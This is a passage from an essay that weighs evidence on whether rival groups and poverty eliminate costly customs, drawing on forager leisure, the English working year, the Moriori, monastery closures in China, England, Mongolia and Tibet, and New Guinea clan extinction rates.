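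People with ample leisure could still be poorly fed. *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"*, a reanalysis of the 1960s data, describes the Dobe !Kung's nutrition and health as precarious at best. The demographer Nancy Howell, who lived with the !Kung for two years, saw a great deal of leisure in the camps but also heard people complain of hunger at all times of the year. Hungry people with free time either chose rest over more food or could not have found much more food by working.

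### The English working year

There are no time-use studies of medieval England. Historians have day wages for English labourers back to the thirteenth century but little direct evidence of how many days a year people worked, so they have often assumed about 250 days to calculate yearly incomes.

In 2011 the economic historians Robert Allen and Jacob Weisdorf reversed this calculation, holding a family's consumption constant and working out how many days a labourer had to work to buy a basic basket of goods. Clark's wheat wages give a rough idea of the result. A family that needs 10,000 calories a day needs about 3,000 pounds of wheat a year, which a man could earn in 169 days at the wage paid in 1400. At the wage paid in 1650 he would need 338 days, more than the 313 days in a year without Sundays, so he could not have earned enough by himself.

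Allen and Weisdorf then compared the days required with independent estimates of the days people worked. They found that the working year of rural labourers grew longer in two periods, the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries and the decades around 1800, and attributed both increases to hardship. Town labourers, by contrast, came to work many more days than the basket required, which left them money for new goods. The method's weakness is that it estimates only how many days a man needed to work. A labourer of 1400 who could feed his family in 169 days might have worked 250 and spent the extra wages on drink.

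In 2019, Jane Humphries and Weisdorf estimated the length of the working year from the pay of men hired by the year. If a man could choose between yearly and daily hire, the two should have been about equally attractive, so dividing a year's pay by a day's wage gives the number of days that casual labourers typically worked. Their estimates imply that historians had assumed too long a working year for the Middle Ages and too short a one for the Industrial Revolution. On their account, incomes began to grow around 1600, two centuries earlier than most historians had thought, and the growth came largely from people working more.

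Dividing yearly pay by the day wage gives an estimate of the working year that is sensitive to small differences between the two kinds of job. If a year's pay was 600 pence and a day's wage was 4, the estimate is 150 days. But if day labourers earned a quarter more than they would have accepted for secure work, the comparable wage is 3.2 pence and the estimate rises to 188 days. Yearly servants were also mostly young and single and lived in their employer's house, so their pay has to include an estimated value for food and lodging. After the Black Death, labour laws capped wages and were meant to force people into yearly service. If employers obeyed the cap on yearly pay more often than the cap on day wages, the method would underestimate the working year.

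The choice between these methods also bears on which of Bouscasse and colleagues' two estimates of England's population response is right. If labourers worked far fewer days after the Black Death, their incomes rose by less than their day wages, so the population was responding to a smaller gain.

Both studies are consistent with a lot of leisure in the fifteenth century, when land was plentiful and food cheap. Unlike the record of church building, this fits Hanson's expectation that people put more into leisure in good times. The studies differ on why people later gave up this leisure. If rural labourers had to work more to feed their families, then poverty removed a luxury, much as the budget claim implies. That claim would not explain the change if they worked more to buy more things while their incomes were rising.

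The most direct evidence on working hours comes from London in a later period. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth used statements by witnesses in criminal trials, who often mentioned what they were doing when the crime took place. According to Bhui and colleagues' summary of his results, the working year of London men grew from about 2,300 hours to 3,300 over the Industrial Revolution. The witnesses were not a random sample of Londoners, let alone of the English, but even half of that increase would be large.

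### Holy days

The Church gave medieval labourers a good part of their time off. By the later Middle Ages an English parish kept roughly 40 to 50 holy days a year besides Sundays, when people were supposed to attend church instead of working. Subtracting 52 Sundays and 45 holy days leaves about 268 working days, so Sundays and holy days can't account for a working year as short as 150 days. If medieval people worked that little, they must have lacked work or chosen not to do it.

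In 1536 Henry VIII's government abolished most of the feasts between July and the end of September, complaining that they encouraged idleness and let crops spoil. An act of 1552, under Edward VI, fixed the number of holy days at 27 and allowed farm workers and fishermen to work on those days when they needed to. That left about 286 working days a year, 7 per cent more than before. If labourers had kept the old feasts and did not take other days off instead, productive labour would have risen by the same proportion, which in the earlier calculations eventually supports about 7 per cent more people.

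Many workers did take other days off. Craftsmen in particular often stayed away from work on Mondays, which they called keeping Saint Monday. Voth found that by about 1800 Londoners had largely stopped resting on both Saint Monday and the remaining holy days.

The English reformers first removed the holidays that fell during harvest, when a day off could mean losing part of the crop. In January there was little to do in the fields, so a feast then did less harm. The Mexican towns that Montero and Yang studied had the same conflict between feasts and farm work, and most of them still keep their feasts on the official day. In England, a government with both religious and economic motives changed the calendar by law. No rival people with fewer holidays took the land, so the episode doesn't support the replacement claim, but it does show that a custom that reduces output can disappear without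 conquest or a difference in fertility.

### What an idle hour costs

A poor farmer may give up very little by resting. Where land is scarce, returns to labor can diminish so far that an extra hour of work adds less food than the worker burns doing it.

When this happens depends on how much energy work uses. In *Energetic Value of Women's Work*, women gathering acorns burned between 132 and 247 calories an hour, about three times as much as at rest. Digging and threshing are harder, so the table assumes that an hour of fieldwork burns 250 calories more than an hour of rest. All the table's figures are illustrative, and the amounts of food added are order-of-magnitude guesses.

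| Extra hour of work | Food added (calories) | Net gain | Net gain if the landlord takes half the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing in ripe grain before a storm | 3,000 | +2,750 | +1,250 |
| Weeding a neglected field | 600 | +350 | +50 |
| Weeding the same field again | 300 | +50 | −100 |
| Digging over a small plot in winter | 150 | −100 | −175 |

The landlord's share matters because the tenant burns all the calories the work takes but keeps only half of the grain. A second weeding that produces slightly more food than it uses up would therefore leave the tenant with a net loss, so stopping after one weeding is not laziness.

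The argument holds for particular seasons but not for the whole year. If the family above grows its 3.65 million calories a year with 2,000 hours of fieldwork, it averages about 1,800 calories an hour. An extra hour spread over the year would then be wasted only if 10 per cent more work raised the harvest by less than about 1.4 per cent. In the earlier examples of diminishing returns, 10 per cent more work raised it by almost 5 per cent. A people who rested for a tenth of the time they could usefully have spent in the fields would therefore have less food and eventually a smaller population.

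These simple calculations also leave out how bodies adjust. According to *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity*, the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, are very active but burn about as much energy a day as Western adults of the same size. If their bodies save energy elsewhere when they work harder, an extra hour of work uses less food than the table assumes, and people give up more net food by staying idle. Rest also helps people recover. Bhui suggested to MIT Sloan that men in physically demanding work may put in fewer hours because it wears them out.

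Finally, farm families could do other work when there was none in the fields. A woman who spun wool through the winter could buy bread with the money, so as markets developed, families lost more income by staying idle in those months. This may partly explain why, in the societies Bhui studied, men who worked for the market worked longer.

Foragers sometimes stopped working because of heat or because there was little worth hunting or gathering. Kaplan calls this sort of free time "enforced idleness". The G/wi of the central Kalahari rest in the shade from about ten in the morning until four, because for much of the year they would risk heatstroke in the open. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of the nut crop around Xai/Xai and heavy rain scattered the game. The !Kung there said that nothing was worth hunting or gathering, and they stayed in camp talking and mending tools.

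*How Much Is Enough?* (Hawkes, O'Connell and two colleagues, 1985) tested whether foragers stop work because they are content with what they have. If they do, better hunters should finish sooner. If they instead hunt for as long as hunting is more useful than anything else they could do, better hunters should usually stay out longer. The study followed 27 men of the Aché, a forest people in Paraguay, who hunted for 6.9 hours a day on average. The better hunters hunted longer, with a strong correlation of 0.64. The men kept hunting even though the camp was eating 3,600 calories per person per day, more than most people need. They could use spare meat to attract women and win allies.

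Evidence from the Aché counts against the idea that foragers everywhere set a low limit on their wants and then rested. Men with shotguns brought in three times as much meat an hour as men with bows, yet they hunted about 7 per cent longer rather than stopping sooner. These men were on foraging trips from a mission settlement, however, so their hours may not represent a normal year.

The calorie argument does not explain every idle day. The anthropologist Melvin Konner described a !Kung woman who would rather go hungry than walk another ten miles to the nut groves in the heat, carrying a child. Two hundred mongongo nuts contain about 2,500 calories, so if the walk burned an extra 900, 72 nuts would have replaced them. Heat, fatigue and the risk to the child must have mattered more to her than calories. Some !Kung also worked less because others would claim whatever they brought back. This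 is the best candidate in these studies for leisure that reduced the food supply, since the camp would have eaten better if its members had kept working. But the rule that made people share also fed them when they found little food themselves.

### Farming and the loss of leisure

The spread of farming looks like a case in which competition destroyed leisure. Farming began in several places from about 12,500 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago it had replaced hunting and gathering as the main way people got their food. Sahlins thought farming made people work harder. The Hadza, whose neighbours farmed, told the anthropologist James Woodburn that they would not take it up because it would mean too much hard work.

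The closest test so far comes from the Agta of the northern Philippines, some of whom still forage while others have taken up farm work. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* (2019), recorded what people in ten camps were doing at four times each day. The 142 adults spent about 35 per cent of daylight hours at leisure. In the camps that foraged least, up to 80 per cent of the work outside camp was not foraging but mostly farm labour. Across the ten camps, an increase in this share from zero to 80 per cent was associated with about 15 percentage points less leisure, or some 12 hours a week if daylight lasts 12 hours. The University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019) gives the difference as around ten hours a week. Most of the difference was among women,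 and the effect on men was too small to distinguish from zero.

With only ten camps, the range around the estimate runs from almost no loss of leisure to nearly twice the estimate. The Agta also differ from the first farmers. Few of them own rice fields, so most of their farm work is on other people's land, and modern wet rice produces far more than early crops did. Agta foragers also benefit from trading with farmers. They trade about half of their meat and fish, and get about two and a half calories of rice for each calorie of meat. A forager in a world without farmers would have had to work longer for the same food.

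Comparisons across many societies do not show the same pattern. *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (Kraft et al., 2021) compares the time and energy that people and other great apes spend getting food. Human foragers and subsistence farmers both spend more energy than the apes but less time, because they get much more food per hour. Kraft and his colleagues argue that this left people time to talk and learn from one another. According to Medical Xpress (2022), they found no evidence that today's subsistence farmers work longer on average than hunter-gatherers. *Why Control Activity?* also finds no significant difference between foragers and farmers without machinery in the energy they use in activity.

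The Agta study compares people from the same population in the same place, which the broader comparisons can't do, but it describes one recent change in one district. The broader comparisons mix very different environments. They also rely on today's foragers, who live mostly on land that farmers did not want, where food is probably harder to find than it was for the foragers whom early farmers displaced. That would make today's foragers work longer than their ancestors did, which could hide a real increase in work under farming. Farming most likely lengthened work in many places, particularly for women, but nobody knows well by how much.

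Whether competition was responsible depends on which groups left more descendants. The more settled and agricultural Agta camps have worse health and more child deaths, but Abigail Page, one of Dyble's co-authors, and others reported in 2016 that extra births more than made up for the deaths. Ancient DNA from Europe shows the same process on a larger scale. Farmers whose ancestors came from Anatolia spread across the continent and largely replaced its foragers, though they also had children with some of them. This fits the replacement claim, and the survival of the Hadza does not contradict it, since their dry country offered farmers little.

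Farmers replaced foragers slowly by the standard of Hanson's peasant cultures. If farmers rose from 1 per cent of the world's people to 90 per cent over the 7,500 years in question, their numbers grew only about 0.09 per cent a year faster than the foragers', or a little over 2 per cent a generation. Farming spread much faster in some regions and hardly at all in others, but the figure falls within the range of losses estimated earlier for an English household that spent a tenth of its income on feasts.

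The case is weaker as evidence that competition removes a *value*. Farmers won out over foragers because an acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of forest, and they might have done so even if foragers had worked as long as farmers. If foragers rested because game was scarce or the sun was too hot, farming changed the return on an extra hour of work without making anyone value rest less. Competition also left farmers with spare time. After some five thousand years of farming, the English still kept more than forty holy days, and Londoners later added a thousand hours to their working year.

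## Costly practices destroyed by rivals and states

Farmers took most of the foragers' land, but nobody can show that the foragers lost it because of their values. The value involved is much easier to identify in some other cases, where an enemy attacked people whose law forbade them to kill, or a government closed monasteries whose land and men it wanted.

### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, 767 kilometres south-east of New Zealand, share Polynesian ancestors with the Māori of the mainland. Davis and Solomon tell Moriori history in *Moriori* (2005), an article for Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia. According to Moriori tradition, rival groups of settlers fought on the islands until a chief named Nunuku-whenua forbade murder and cannibalism for ever and cursed anyone who disobeyed. Men with a quarrel could still fight with staffs, but they stopped at first blood.

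The length of the peace is uncertain. Davis and Solomon put Nunuku's law 24 generations before 1835, or about 600 years, but they also date the settlement of the islands to about 1500, which leaves 335 years at most.

While the Moriori were alone, the law probably did them no harm. At their peak, about 2,000 people in nine tribes lived on the islands, and a tribe that kept the peace avoided losing lives and food to war. The Moriori also castrated some baby boys to limit births, although this would have worked only if it left some women without partners.

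Outsiders arrived in 1791, when the crew of a British ship shot a man who was defending his fishing nets. The elders decided that their own people were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting future visitors. Sealers later wiped out the seals that had fed and clothed the islanders, brought new diseases, and carried news of the islands to New Zealand.

In November 1835 two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, began moving to the Chatham Islands on a European ship, the *Rodney*. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* gives about 470 people on the first voyage and 430 on the second. Most of the first group were sick when they landed, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. The newcomers had muskets and soon made clear that they meant to take the land. At a council, the younger Moriori men argued for fighting because the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders replied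 that Nunuku's law against killing was a covenant with their gods, and the council agreed to keep it.

The newcomers killed about 300 Moriori, between a fifth and a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest, without losing anyone to the Moriori. Elders recorded 1,561 Moriori deaths between 1835 and 1863 from violence, disease and *kongenge* (despair). Only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862. (These figures imply a population of under 1,700, including women and children, which is hard to reconcile with Davis and Solomon's report that 1,000 men attended the council.) Nearly all the Māori had returned to the mainland by 1870, when a court awarded 97.3 per cent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga because they had occupied it in 1840.

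The Moriori fit the replacement claim better than any other case. Like the Tasmanians, they kept their customs for centuries while they had no rivals, but once rivals arrived, they lost their land and freedom within weeks.

The law's contribution to the defeat is harder to judge. If the Moriori had attacked the first shipload while most of the passengers were sick, they might well have won, but more ships could have followed. Willingness to fight did not save other peoples from enemies with more guns. Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama had themselves left Taranaki, on the North Island, under pressure from better-armed tribes. Disease would also have killed many Moriori whatever they decided. Hanson describes the general problem in his Overcoming Bias post on culture-oriented history: rivals carry whole packages of customs, which rise or fall together when one side wins.

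The Moriori commitment to peace survived their defeat. In the 2013 census, 738 people gave Moriori as their tribe, and the Moriori now begin their letters with *me rongo*, "with peace".

### Monasteries that governments closed

A government can also suppress a custom among its own subjects. In 845 the Tang emperor Wuzong ordered his officials to close almost all the Buddhist monasteries in China. His edict claimed that they were demolishing more than 4,600 monasteries and 40,000 smaller chapels, returning 260,500 monks and nuns to lay life, and putting 150,000 temple slaves on the tax rolls. The government listed about 4.96 million households that year. Assuming five people per household, the monks and nuns made up about 1 per cent of the registered population, or about 1.7 per cent with the slaves.

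In his edict, Emperor Wuzong complained that monks and nuns ate and wore what other people had to grow and weave. The court had just paid for campaigns against the Uighurs and a rebellious province, and it melted down bronze statues to make coins. Wuzong had religious as well as financial motives. He was a committed Daoist, and he also expelled the clergy of the Christian and Zoroastrian temples, who numbered only two or three thousand and can't have been much of a burden on the treasury.

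Wuzong died in 846, and his successor let the monasteries reopen. Buddhism still had many lay believers whose sons could become monks, but the Christian church had relied much more on foreigners and had died out in China by the late tenth century. According to the diary of Ennin, a Japanese monk travelling in China, several governors north of the Yellow River ignored the order to close monasteries. Their provinces remained largely independent of the court until the dynasty fell, even though they kept their monks.

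An earlier closure looks more like the kind of competition that Hanson describes. In 574 Emperor Wu of the Northern Zhou, who ruled north-western China, abolished the Buddhist and Daoist clergy, partly to strengthen his state and army. In 577 he conquered the Northern Qi, a richer rival with a great many monks. But the Qi court had recently executed its best generals, which may have contributed more to its defeat than its monasteries did. The emperor died in 578, and his successors soon restored Buddhism. The Sui dynasty, which strongly favoured Buddhism, reunited China in 589.

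Henry VIII's government closed about 800 religious houses in England and Wales between 1536 and 1541. The houses held perhaps 12,000 monks, nuns and friars, fewer than one person in 200, but had a larger combined income than the Crown's ordinary revenue. The first act accused the monks of vice but applied only to houses with an income below £200 a year, which suggests that vice was mostly a pretext. The Crown sold much of the land within a decade to pay for wars against France and Scotland. The king also had political reasons for the closures. The friaries owned little worth selling, but his government closed them too, and some friars had preached against his break with Rome.

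After Henry VIII closed England's monasteries, the peasants who had supported the monks still paid rent, but the surplus went to the king and then to the gentry instead of to abbots. Only about 2,000 of the people in the closed houses were nuns, so the closures can't have changed the number of births much. England was also under no pressure from rivals without monasteries. France and Spain kept theirs, and Spain remained stronger than England for the rest of the century.

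Mongolia's government used far more violence, against a far larger share of the population. The communists taxed the monasteries heavily, and in 1932 they put down a rebellion that many monks had joined. Between 1937 and 1939, under pressure from Stalin, they closed nearly all of the country's roughly 700 monasteries and executed about 17,000 monks. They were hostile to religion itself, but the monasteries also owned large herds and kept men out of the army. Japan had occupied neighbouring Manchuria since 1931 and was courting Buddhists, which gave the communists a military reason to act. Monasteries have reopened since 1990, but monks are now a tiny share of Mongolian men, and some of them marry.

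### Tibet's army

In Tibet, the monasteries hindered the creation of a stronger army. Ganden, Drepung and Sera, the great monasteries around Lhasa, date from the early fifteenth century. For much of their history, other powers did most of the serious fighting on Tibet's behalf. A Mongol khan put the fifth Dalai Lama in power in 1642. Armies of the Qing dynasty, which then ruled China, drove out the Dzungars (western Mongols) in 1720 and invaders from Nepal in 1792. Tibet could therefore keep a very large clergy without suffering the full military consequences.

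This protection ended when the Qing dynasty fell in 1912. The thirteenth Dalai Lama declared independence, and around 1920 his government planned to enlarge its army from about 5,000 men to 15,000 or more. To pay for this, it needed to tax the great estates, many of which monasteries owned. The abbots objected to the tax and feared officers with foreign ideas. In 1923 the Panchen Lama, the second most important figure in Tibetan Buddhism, fled to China after the government demanded that his estates pay a large part of the army's costs. By 1925 the Dalai Lama had turned against his commanders and dropped the plan.

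In October 1950 about 40,000 Chinese troops defeated some 8,000 Tibetans in the east, and the next year China took control. The historian Melvyn Goldstein has argued that the monasteries' resistance in the 1920s left Tibet unable to defend itself. That resistance probably did remove any chance of a modern army, but such an army might not have been enough. Central Tibet had about 110,000 monks and nuns in the 1950s. If a quarter of them had been soldiers instead, Tibet would have had perhaps 25,000 more troops, against a Chinese army of several million. A larger army might have delayed the invasion or won Tibet better terms.

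Mass monasticism had lasted more than five centuries in Tibet when China closed most monasteries in central Tibet after an uprising in 1959. In a 1962 petition to the Chinese government, the Panchen Lama reported that only about 70 of the region's more than 2,500 monasteries were still open, and that the number of monks and nuns had fallen to about 7,000. Many monasteries have reopened under state control since about 1980, and the Gansu families in the 2017 survey resumed sending sons to monasteries as soon as they could.

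People have long suspected that religion weakens states in this way. Richerson and Boyd (2001), in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, mention Edward Gibbon's "notorious hypothesis" that Christianity, which he saw as timid and pacifist, helped bring down the Roman Empire. But the eastern half of the empire was at least as Christian as the western and lasted almost a thousand years longer. Many of the peoples who took over the west were also Christian.

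### How fast one group replaces another

These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often rivals remove each other's customs. The best figures come from the highlands of New Guinea, where anthropologists worked soon after colonial governments stopped the fighting, and sometimes before. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used the anthropologists' accounts to estimate how many clans disappeared in each 25-year generation.

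In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Peter Turchin reports a clan extinction rate of 18 per cent per generation for the Mae Enga, among whom about 35 per cent of men died of causes related to war. Across the peoples in the study he cites, extinction rates ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, give 10 per cent for the same study, perhaps because they averaged the cases differently. A clan could expect to last about six generations at the median rate and ten at Zhang and Mace's.

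Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a custom that helped groups win would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose only clans without the custom collapse, and the surviving clans fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. At an extinction rate *e*, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*) each generation.

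| Clans without the custom that collapse per generation | Time for the custom to spread from 10% to 90% of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6,800 years |
| 10% | 1,040 years |
| 16.7% | 600 years |
| 31.3% | 290 years |

If clans with the custom took over all the vacated land, these times would halve. But the calculation also assumes the custom gives complete protection. If it only halved the risk, the 600 years in the third row would become about 1,150.

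By this measure, war between clans could eliminate a burdensome custom faster than differences in fertility within a village, which might reduce it by about 5 per cent a generation. But replacement could still take six centuries, which is too slow to support Hanson's claim that neighbours quickly replaced maladapted peasant cultures.

The New Guinea evidence is also weaker than it appears in the table. It comes from a handful of peoples on one island, and much of it depends on old men's memories. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), two of whom took part in the original study, concede that it contains little information on the winners' customs. A clan could have lost because it was small or unlucky. When a clan broke up, most of its members fled to relatives in other clans and stayed there, so a defeat seldom ended their family lines.

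Turchin also argues that warring clans usually share a language and most customs, so a war between them can't select for or against a festival that they all hold. Whole peoples rarely disappeared. New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages, which Turchin attributes to mountains and forests that kept wars small. On open plains such as the Eurasian steppe, one people after another has spread over thousands of kilometres and replaced the local languages.

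Languages give a very crude estimate of how often whole cultures vanish. Zhang and Mace cite estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 languages before farming spread, compared with about 6,000 today. Over ten thousand years, that is a net loss of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent per generation. The total number of losses must be higher, because new languages also formed, and many of the losses are recent. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson has complained that cultures "hardly ever die anymore", which implies that they used to die often. Clans did, at least in New Guinea, but the larger groups that share a religion or a calendar of feasts do not seem to have.

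In southern Sudan in the nineteenth century, the Nuer expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka, another cattle-keeping people. Richerson and colleagues cite the anthropologist Raymond Kelly's finding that Nuer customs about the cattle paid at marriage held larger tribes together, so the Nuer could bring more men to a fight. Many of the defeated Dinka became Nuer. The Dinka customs were not especially costly, but they supported smaller groups.

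The second case is from the Great Basin in the western United States. Richerson and Boyd describe the archaeologists Robert Bettinger and Martin Baumhoff's theory that speakers of Numic languages spread across the region a few hundred years ago by relying more heavily on plant foods. The earlier inhabitants specialised in hunting and did not switch, perhaps because men's prestige depended on the hunt and gathering was women's work. If so, they lost their land because they held to a value, as Hanson would predict. But archaeologists cannot determine from excavation why they kept hunting, and they may not have known how to live on seeds.

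Richerson and Boyd also explain why inferior institutions can last long. A farmer can see that a neighbour's plough works better and try one in a corner of a field, but a foreign legal system is hard to observe, impossible to try on a small scale, and likely to clash with existing customs. People also gain from following the same rules as everyone else, so nobody wants to change first. China took some 800 years to replace aristocratic government with officials chosen on merit, and this way of choosing officials spread widely abroad only in modern times.

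People who agree that a rule is bad can change it without pressure from a rival group. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a 2020 review, describes the Turkish fishing village of Alanya, which was overfishing its waters in the 1970s. Over about ten years of trial and error, the villagers worked out a new system for allocating fishing spots. The review concludes that competition between groups is too slow to explain changes like this one.

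### The Shakers

The Shakers declined without being conquered or shut down. This Christian sect, led by Ann Lee, came to America from England in 1774. Its members lived in celibate communities and held their property in common. The sect grew through religious revivals and by raising orphans and other children. It had about 3,500 members in 1840 and fewer than 900 in 1900, while the population of the United States more than quadrupled. By 2017 only two members were left, in Maine.

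If each lasting recruit stayed for 40 years, a population of 3,500 Shakers needed about 88 of them a year to maintain its size. After the Civil War fewer adults converted, orphanages took in many children who might have gone to the Shakers, and most of the children the Shakers did raise left when they grew up. Factory and shop work gave young people other ways to earn a living.

Catholic and Buddhist orders can recruit from the families of millions of married believers, but the Shakers had hardly any lay followers. A family that joined gave up having children, so each generation of recruits had to come from outside the faith. Even so, the sect has lasted more than two centuries, much longer than most American communes, which fits Sosis and Bressler's finding about strict religious rules.

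### Lost and surviving practices compared

Setting these cases beside two customs that survived gives some idea of what made the difference.

| Practice and outcome | Rivals without it | What others could seize | Source of new holders | Support from the powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori ban on killing: land lost in 1835 | None until 1835 | All the land | The Moriori's own children | Elders upheld it |
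| Chinese monasteries: closed in 845, soon reopened | Few | Taxpayers, land, bronze | Lay families | Emperor hostile, his successor friendly |
| English monasteries: closed for centuries | Few | Land worth more than royal revenue | Lay families | King and buyers of the land hostile |
| Mongolian monasteries: closed, partly reopened | Soviet Union, Japan | Herds, soldiers | Lay families | Government hostile until 1990 |
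| Tibetan monasteries: closed, partly reopened | China's communist state | Territory, estates | Lay families | Strong until the 1950s |
| Shaker celibacy: dwindled | Everyone around them | Little | Converts, orphans | None |
| Badly timed Mexican feasts: survive | Towns with better dates | Little | Townspeople's children | Priests and local sponsors |
| Ramadan fast: survives | Many countries | Nothing | Muslims' children, converts | Strong |

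Contact with rivals explains less than the replacement claim implies. It was decisive for the Moriori, but Mexican towns and Muslim countries have kept their customs for centuries while living beside people who don't share them. How much a government could gain by ending a practice fits the cases better. Monasteries owned land, herds and bronze that a government could take, and they held men it could tax or enlist. Customs such as fasting leave nothing to seize. A government can still ban such customs, as England did with its harvest holy days, but it gains less by doing so.

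Support from rulers mattered most to whether a practice survived, since every closure came under a hostile ruler, either a domestic one or a conqueror. The closures are limited evidence about competition, because a king who takes a monastery's land may leave his people no stronger and their customs no better adapted. Under Levine and Modica's theory, the closures would be evidence of selection only if states that closed their monasteries later defeated those that kept them. Among these cases, only the Northern Zhou clearly did.

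Recruitment affected whether the monasteries came back, though it did not protect them from closure. In China and Tibet, families were ready to send sons when the bans ended. England had such families too, but the gentry had bought the monasteries' land. When Mary I tried to restore Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to confirm the new owners' titles. She reopened only a handful of houses, and Elizabeth I closed them again in 1559.

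Eight cases can't support firm conclusions, particularly since they are famous ones whose outcomes everybody knows.

### Whether poverty did the work

Wuzong's treasury was short of money after his military campaigns, and Henry VIII's was short before his. The Shakers lost recruits while America was getting richer. None of the closures began with hungry families giving up a practice they were too poor to keep up. In Gansu, some parents sent a son to the monastery because they were too poor to raise him, so poverty can even supply a costly practice with new members.

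English rural labourers in the sixteenth century are the best example of people giving up a luxury because of poverty, if Allen and Weisdorf are right that hardship made them work more days. A household can give up a day of rest on its own, but it can't close a monastery or cancel a festival that its neighbours expect it to help pay for. If it withdraws, it may lose their help in a famine.

Norse Greenland is a possible exception. A few thousand farmers there built stone churches, supported a bishop and sent tithes to Rome in walrus ivory. The colony disappeared in the fifteenth century, and Richerson and Boyd attribute its end to a colder climate. If they are right, hardship ended these practices only because the people who kept them were gone. The Inuit, who had no churches to support, survived the same cold, but their much greater skill at hunting seals through winter ice probably mattered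 more than not having to send tithes.

### Customs that left no record

Hanson's defenders could reply that competition removed the worst customs before anyone recorded them. The 2020 review allows for this, noting that in a survey of 60 cultures people everywhere approved of much the same things, such as bravery, returning favours and helping relatives, and that groups with harmful norms may already have been replaced. Zhang and Mace similarly point out that researchers build family trees of languages and cultures mainly from living groups, so extinct ones can stay hidden.

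The objection is sound, and it resembles the problem of peoples who built nothing in stone. By the earlier arithmetic, a custom that halved its holders' surviving children would nearly vanish within two centuries if it gained no recruits. Customs that lasted long enough for a historian to notice must therefore be less harmful, better at recruiting or more useful than those that did not, so we cannot use them to work out what share of costly customs survives. A few clear exceptions among them are still enough to refute the sweeping claim in *Our Big Oops*.

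Some records, like those of the American communes, include the failures. Zhang and Mace describe a study, in which both took part, that traced Islamic sects, including extinct ones, from the seventh century to the twentieth. Sects that believed the end of the world was near died out sooner, even after the researchers accounted for how the sects were related by descent. But the researchers could not control for the sects' circumstances, and a sect may come to expect the end of the world because its enemies already threaten it, much as the Xhosa turned to prophecy after their defeats.
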